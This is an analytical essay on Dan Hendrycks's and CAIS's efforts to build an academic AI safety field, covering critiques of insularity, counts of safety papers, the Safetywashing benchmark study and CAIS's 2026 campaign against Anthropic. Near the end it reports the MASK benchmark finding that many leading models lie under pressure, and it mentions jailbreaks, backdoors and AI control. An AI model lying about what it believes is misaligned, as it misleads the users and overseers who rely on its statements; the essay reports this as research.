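Even if people are recruited directly into AI safety, it's unclear where they should work. One objection to universities is that they reward short, publishable papers on current systems, while the central alignment problems concern systems that don't exist yet and may take years of concentrated work. On this view, researchers will rarely solve those problems by accident while working on something else. If so, Hendrycks's plan to attract academics with interesting problems could produce a large field working on the wrong ones.

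Defenders of academic research start from its size. One rough estimate from around 2020 had between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, compared with 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, since late 2018. Only 37 of the 94 were known to be full-time. The estimate broke down the relevant share of academic AI research, R, as follows:

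R = (C × O × L) + (S × L)

Here C is the share of research on capabilities, O is the fraction of that work that also helps short-term safety, S is the share of research on short-term safety, and L is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps in the long term.

As an illustration, 90,000 academics and an R of 1 per cent would give 900 researchers. Under the estimate's assumption that their work is 80 per cent less useful than work aimed directly at advanced AI, they would be equivalent to 180 people, still more than the 94. But one commenter thought that not aiming at the problem might reduce useful work by anything from 10 to 98 per cent. At 98 per cent, the 900 researchers would be equivalent to only 18 people. If short-term and long-term safety are different kinds of problem, L is close to zero, and so is the academics' whole contribution.

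Nobody has measured the discount, so the calculation can't settle the dispute. But moving academics from a 98 per cent discount to an 80 per cent discount would multiply their contribution by ten, with no new recruits. Sceptics of academia therefore have a reason to support field-building, provided it changes what academics aim at. A workshop or prize that only relabels existing research as "safety" would be worth very little.

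Critics also have practical complaints about universities. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer, an AI news site, that academic computer science is not structured to support training at the scale of frontier models. Hobbhahn complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Both points are fair, and CAIS's cluster helped with the first only on a modest scale.

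Other reasons for avoiding academic publishing are less convincing. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that non-academic safety researchers tended to give him three: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The first reason suggests insularity.

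Like Hendrycks, others on the EA Forum defended peer review to the existing community. They argued that its value comes from reviewers who are technically experienced, stand outside the author's circle and can block a paper's publication. Forum commenters can't block a post, so its author can leave a good objection unanswered deep in a thread, where few people will read it. They also thought complaints about slowness were misplaced, because getting a large group to agree on what is true takes time under any system. Reviewers do sometimes accept unfamiliar ideas. In 2022, a peer-reviewed venue backed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published an argument that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners would, under certain conditions, very likely kill everyone.

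Researchers can get peer review without a university job. A reader replied on Transformer that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference. This makes the choice between academia and other settings less stark, since a non-profit can run experiments quickly and still submit the results to outside reviewers.

Navaie (2026) raises a more awkward problem for Hendrycks in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arguing that the habits of machine learning are not good enough for safety. Machine-learning researchers mostly try to show that a system can do something and report its average performance, whereas safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when an attacker or the system itself is working against the test. Even if a model passes 99.9 per cent of the time, the 0.1 per cent of cases in which it fails may be the only ones that matter for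 safety.

Navaie also looked at ten alignment papers, on topics ranging from training with human feedback to robustness. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is very small and Navaie coded it alone, but even the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 27.8 per cent. Some of the papers cover subjects that academics have studied for years, so insularity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 2021 paper stressed rare and severe failures, but PAIS relied heavily on benchmarks and anonymous review to keep standards up, and neither requires anyone to repeat an experiment.

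Some community-builders think AI safety is already too academic. *AI safety undervalues founders* blames the academic roots of EA and rationalism for a culture that admires original research more than organising people and building institutions. That complaint is compatible with Hendrycks's approach, which relied on academics to do the research but also needed founders to set up the courses, prizes and computing.

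### Whether a shared worldview helps research

People who share a worldview can work together quickly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. People with a shared worldview also need less supervision because they want the same outcome, but they may all make the same mistake.

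In April 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published the most developed criticism of this kind in the journal *First Monday*. They argued that the field's community-building and its production of knowledge, including papers and prize competitions, reinforce each other. They imagined a computer-science student who joins a campus group, reads its recommended books and forums, and takes a job at a technology company. The student keeps reading research from the same forums and eventually notices that this community is shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

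The argument challenges CAIS because it includes prizes and papers in the loop, and Hendrycks had treated these as ordinary tools of a scientific field. If the same small group chooses the question, pays for the answers and judges them, a competition can look open even though the entries mostly repeat the group's own ideas. CAIS's 2022 workshop is an obvious case to worry about, since it offered money to authors who added an x-risk analysis to their papers.

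Ahmed would probably not accept a move into established institutions as a solution. On the philosophy podcast Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she gave the example of a $20 million pool of grants at the US National Science Foundation, which she described as a way of pumping the movement's work through slower, more traditional institutions. Hendrycks could point to the same pool as a success, because academics apply for such grants in the usual way. Knowing where the money came from doesn't settle the more important question of whether a researcher who takes it can reach conclusions the original community dislikes and keep getting funded.

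A good general reply to Ahmed and her colleagues is that every research field uses the same institutions to recruit people and produce knowledge. Biology students join a laboratory, read its papers and later review work by people who trained in similar laboratories. To show that AI safety has an unusual problem, a critic would need to compare it with other fields and find that its errors survive longer. Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and deliberately left out parallel ones, so they had no such comparison.

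Their starting point also limits their conclusions. Ahmed told Overthink that they first identified people in AI safety by looking at the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business before it collapsed in 2022. A search that begins with an EA-aligned funder will find many people with EA connections, but it provides little evidence of how many safety researchers have none.

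The search also turned up people who didn't fit the theory well. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to get out of teaching for a semester and thought of it as just another grant. She saw this as a failure to ask about the ideological project behind the money. Their attitude could equally be evidence that academics can take EA money without adopting EA beliefs, which is roughly what Hendrycks was counting on.

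The journal's review process was unusual too. The special issue's editors told Hendrix that contributors had reviewed one another's papers, several of which had been hard to publish elsewhere. The editors blamed pressure within computing not to criticise the community, and they may be right. Safety researchers who post on LessWrong because academic reviewers don't understand them make a very similar complaint.

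Other scholars have found less unity. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared EA's work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and described EA's ambitions to direct the production of knowledge as "various and contested". Interviews are a more direct way to measure agreement in the field. In a separate study, Ahmed's group asked alignment researchers what they did each day and how they knew they were making progress. FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts a standard list of questions, beginning with what they expected the first human-level AI to look like. That sample can show a range of opinion but is too small to show how common each opinion is.

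Celia Ford's late-2025 article for Transformer gives a more concrete example of what a closed circle might get wrong. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers from its internal parts, had become extremely popular among new safety researchers. Hendrycks called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Researchers in natural-language processing complained that the newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe noted in 2024 that academics were joining in too, partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

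Hendrycks and Woodside wanted a larger field partly because they hoped that many independent centres would keep the community from betting too heavily on one approach. Universities won't provide that protection if they depend on the same few funders and follow them into the same subject. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

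Insularity also affects whether outsiders listen. Saphra said academics used to be as wary of AI safety as people are of someone trying to convert them to a religion. She also told Ford that safety had become a very popular topic among students. That change is much of what Hendrycks had wanted, though ChatGPT probably did more than any workshop to bring it about.

One reader replied that most of Ford's criticism felt a few years out of date, noting that the course provider BlueDot Impact was buying LinkedIn advertisements to reach people outside EA. The reader also noted that researchers now worked in companies, government institutes, start-ups and universities, and doubted that academia would prove less insular in a fair comparison. Another reader cited a £15 million grant programme at the UK AI Security Institute that could fund only half the projects it wanted to support. These are good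 answers to the claim that the field recruits only its friends, but they are weaker on funding, because an organisation can advertise to strangers and still rely on one donor. Ford's publisher, Transformer, has the same problem, since the article discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

### CAIS and EA money

The same criticism can also be made of CAIS. Hendrycks was telling the field to welcome people who did not subscribe to EA, but he came from the EA network himself, and EA-aligned donors funded some of CAIS's outreach. Good Ventures, the foundation that worked with Open Philanthropy, paid for CAIS's philosophy fellowship and some of its early prizes.

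CAIS's funding shows that it was not independent of the older network. Donors who cared about x-risk could decide which of its early programmes went ahead, and a professor who won a prize might not have known why it was offered. CAIS's programmes therefore aren't evidence that academic machine learning would have taken up safety without EA's help.

The criticism is much weaker as a charge of hypocrisy. Hendrycks objected to making EA a condition of belonging to the field, but he never asked EA donors to stop supporting it. He and Woodside wrote openly that people motivated by x-risk would have to keep funding and steering the research. Not all the money came from EA, since Schmidt Sciences sponsored SafeBench. Hendrycks, himself a grantee, also put part of the blame for the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability on grant-makers, which was unlikely to please them.

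## What has come of the approach by 2026

Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety. Nobody has surveyed researchers to see how many do, but several groups have counted conference papers, which is a reasonable substitute because the field judges researchers by their papers. By these counts, safety's share has grown more than tenfold since 2020 but is still far below a third.

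### How large the field has become

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. A language model then checked every paper that matched at least one keyword and discarded those that belonged to neither subject, leaving 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that were for safety, so three safety matches and one ethics match would give 0.75. They called a paper "pure safety" if it scored 1, "pure ethics" if it scored 0, and "mixed" if it scored in between.

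They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Pure safety papers made up 2.8 per cent of everything the conferences published, or 3.4 per cent with the mixed papers included, which is about a tenth of the share Hendrycks wanted.

Safety's share of papers has grown rapidly, which that average doesn't show. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that it rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics. The conferences accepted 20,160 papers in 2025, so about 1,300 were on safety, and a third would have been 6,720 papers. A separate count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS alone put safety at 1.5 per cent in 2023, 4.2 per cent in 2024 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. If the share keeps rising by about two percentage points a year, it will reach a third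 around 2038.

All these figures depend on what counts as safety. Silva included only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put work on robustness and uncertainty in narrower models in a separate class. Much of that class would count as safety under the 2021 paper's definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counts far more work as safety. According to ETO's *AI safety*, authors in the United States contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua universities produced the most. ETO gives no figure for AI research as a whole, so nobody can compare its total with the one-third target.

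Estimates of full-time staff have grown more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put technical safety at about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, twice the 2022 figure, with another 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. These figures came from a list of organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it, with staff numbers guessed from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Readers thought the list omitted dozens of organisations. The fitted growth rate for technical staff was 21 per cent a year, and one reader estimated that the field working on AI capabilities was growing by 30 to 40 per cent. On those numbers, the specialised safety workforce was shrinking relative to the rest of AI while safety's share of papers rose.

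Both can be true if most of the new papers come from people outside the specialised organisations, and the three-conference count suggests that they do. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954, or 16 per cent, in 2026. Open Philanthropy was by far the most common philanthropic funder, but authors credited it in only 120 of roughly 2,300 papers over the whole period. The search relied on a fixed list of organisations and missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, far too few to explain the fall. This is the best evidence that safety has become the sort of field Hendrycks asked for, which people can enter without going through the older community.

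It is much harder to say how much of this CAIS caused. The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT made language models the main subject of machine learning. The three conferences accepted 471 safety papers in those two years. CAIS's computing cluster supported 109 papers by the end of 2024, some on other subjects or published elsewhere, so it supported less than a quarter of the 471. Courses, prizes and workshops may have influenced more authors, but nobody has traced their influence.

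As the field grew, researchers also spread less evenly across topics than Hendrycks and Woodside had hoped. Interpretability, whose popularity Hendrycks called misguided, was the largest subject in the three-conference count, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers. Only nine papers were about AI control, which studies how to use models safely when nobody can be sure of their intentions.

### Who works with whom

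Roytburg and Miller also looked at who had published together among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection. Of these collaborations, 83.1 per cent stayed within safety or within ethics. Random pairing between two groups of similar size would give about 50 per cent, so the two subjects are separate.

The headline figure of 83.1 per cent probably leaves out authors who have written on both safety and ethics, who are the most likely to collaborate across the two fields. These 2,328 people make up just over half the authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' collaborations were with other ethics authors. Those two numbers combine to give exactly 83.1 per cent if only links among authors who wrote in a single field are counted. If they calculated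 it that way, specialists in one field seldom write with specialists in the other, but most authors who publish repeatedly have written on both.

They also argued that contact between the groups depends on a few brokers, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. In their more convincing reachability test, chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

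None of this measures the kind of insularity that worried Hendrycks. The network has no data on authors' beliefs, and a computer-security researcher who studies attacks on chatbots and has never heard of effective altruism counts as a pure safety author. Silva does call the safety community insular and says it developed mainly outside universities, but takes that description from earlier critics.

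In Silva's data, only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. The classifiers processed only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any discussion in the body of a paper. Still, few authors in the larger field seem to describe their work as the 2021 paper did, when it tied each of its problems to a near-term risk to reach researchers who cared about the present.

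### Safetywashing

Hendrycks's plan relied heavily on benchmarks, and it fails if those labelled "safety" mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), a CAIS-led study that Hendrycks proposed and co-wrote, tested how common such benchmarks are. The title means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is its result on that combination:

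Capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Here B is the table of standardised results, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and PC₁ is the list of weights. This single score captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. A large Mixtral model scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ran the models on safety benchmarks, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. For each benchmark they calculated the Spearman correlation with capability, which compares two rankings and runs from 100 per cent if they are identical to −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. The general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

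| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with users' preferences | MT-Bench | 79 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81 |
| Material for testing oversight of stronger models | QuALITY | 89 |
| Robustness to older kinds of misleading text | ANLI | 82 |
| Bias | BBQ (ambiguous questions), CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | −37 to 33 |
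| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three attacks on HarmBench | −43 to −28 |
| Restraint in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −67 |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge | WMDP | −88 to −81 |

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Hendrycks had helped create some of these, including ETHICS and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen to fool image classifiers. Scores on ImageNet-A correlated 98 per cent with ordinary accuracy. Ren and colleagues suggested that ImageNet-A might have measured something distinct in earlier models, so a benchmark can start out useful and become redundant.

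The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. Two common measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gave opposite results. The Brier score had a 96 per cent correlation with accuracy across language models, and root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20 per cent. The reason is that the Brier score is a sum:

Brier score = average (accuracy − confidence)² + average [accuracy × (1 − accuracy)]

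Suppose one model is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, and another is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But the second term is 0.09 for the stronger model and 0.24 for the weaker one, and lower is better. A company could therefore report a better Brier score and appear to have improved its model's calibration when it had only made the model more accurate.

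These results undermine the safeguard that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022, when they asked researchers to report a method's effects on safety and capability together. The safeguard relied on researchers following a norm, and by 2024 Hendrycks and his co-authors had lost confidence in norms. Early researchers on corrupted images had proposed scores that controlled for accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Google DeepMind had reported progress on a part of a bias test that the test's designers included only to check ordinary question-answering. The study also named grant applications as a cause of safetywashing, which is awkward for field-builders because the more money and prestige they attach to safety, the more reason researchers have to use the label.

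The method has limits. A strong correlation doesn't make a property unimportant, and the models ranged from tiny to very large, which tends to strengthen any link with size. The verdict on scalable oversight, the supervision of models that outperform their supervisors, is the weakest because it rests on two sets of difficult questions that researchers use as material for experiments. Capable models would be expected to answer them well, and this is little evidence of whether a particular method of supervision works. A strong negative correlation can also be misleading. The weakest models look safest on WMDP because they know the least, so a developer could improve the score by building a worse model.

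Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers claim progress on safety only when it exceeds what capability gains would produce. They also wanted designers to build the control for capability into the benchmark itself, so that nobody has to remember to apply it.

CAIS and the data company Scale AI tried this the following year. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) from honesty (whether it states what it believes). They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that many leading models lied under pressure. Hendrycks's plan had needed benchmarks like this from the start, where a researcher cannot win just by training a bigger model. But designing one takes much more work than relabelling a test of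 knowledge, and the correlation can return with each new generation of models.

### From field-building to public campaigns

CAIS addressed the public before the academic field had grown. In May 2023, about a year after its first programmes, it published a one-sentence declaration that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. CAIS said in *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) that it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The declaration was more explicit than Hendrycks had been two years earlier, when he kept existential risk implicit to avoid putting off academics.

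CAIS began working on legislation through a separate advocacy organisation, the CAIS Action Fund. The fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. During this period Hendrycks also advised AI companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, on safety.

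By late 2026 Hendrycks was openly hostile to much of the AI industry. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published that September, he wrote that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much well-being they produce, has strongly influenced effective altruism (EA). In 2021 Hendrycks had asked only that safety research welcome people who did not subscribe to EA, but by 2026 he was treating a philosophy close to it as dangerous when held by people building AI.

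On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS also said Anthropic had dropped a unilateral commitment to pause and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. Hendrycks said the signatories, who agreed on little else, were all alarmed by a firm that had come to regard "its own dominance" as good for everyone.

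In the press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it had joined a coalition, but six days later Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that CAIS had led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed it. Opposition to Anthropic had brought together people from camps that rarely write papers together. The signatories included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations; Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

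Also on 18 November, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at the New York Times DealBook Summit. The moderator said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". He would exempt specialised systems such as DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

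This turn does not seem to have been an admission that academic field-building was too slow, though safety's 6.4 per cent share of papers in 2025 is consistent with that reading. CAIS published the extinction statement in 2023, when its programmes were too new to have failed, and it was still running the cluster in late 2026. Hendrycks also complained about companies rather than academics. In 2021 he and his co-authors had expected researchers to make safety methods cheap enough for regulators to require. His account in 2026 suggests, though he did not say so, that this plan lacked the regulators it needed.

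Another reading is that technical work gave Hendrycks the standing to campaign. His 2022 advice to contribute a great deal before complaining is consistent with this. Well-known scientists may have been more willing to sign a statement from a productive machine-learning researcher than from an unknown activist, but no signatory has been quoted as giving that reason, and Hinton and Bengio had earned their own authority decades before CAIS existed. The link is even weaker for the 2026 statement, because mathematicians and philosophers outnumber machine-learning academics among its listed signatories.

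Campaigning could also make field-building harder. Many students who take a safety course hope to work at a leading AI company, and some may hesitate to join programmes run by an organisation that publicly attacks one of the field's largest employers. But the pause Hendrycks proposed would give those students plenty of work. He wanted companies to use it to make models more reliable, close jailbreaks and backdoors, and help patch critical infrastructure, all of which were on the research agenda he published in 2021.
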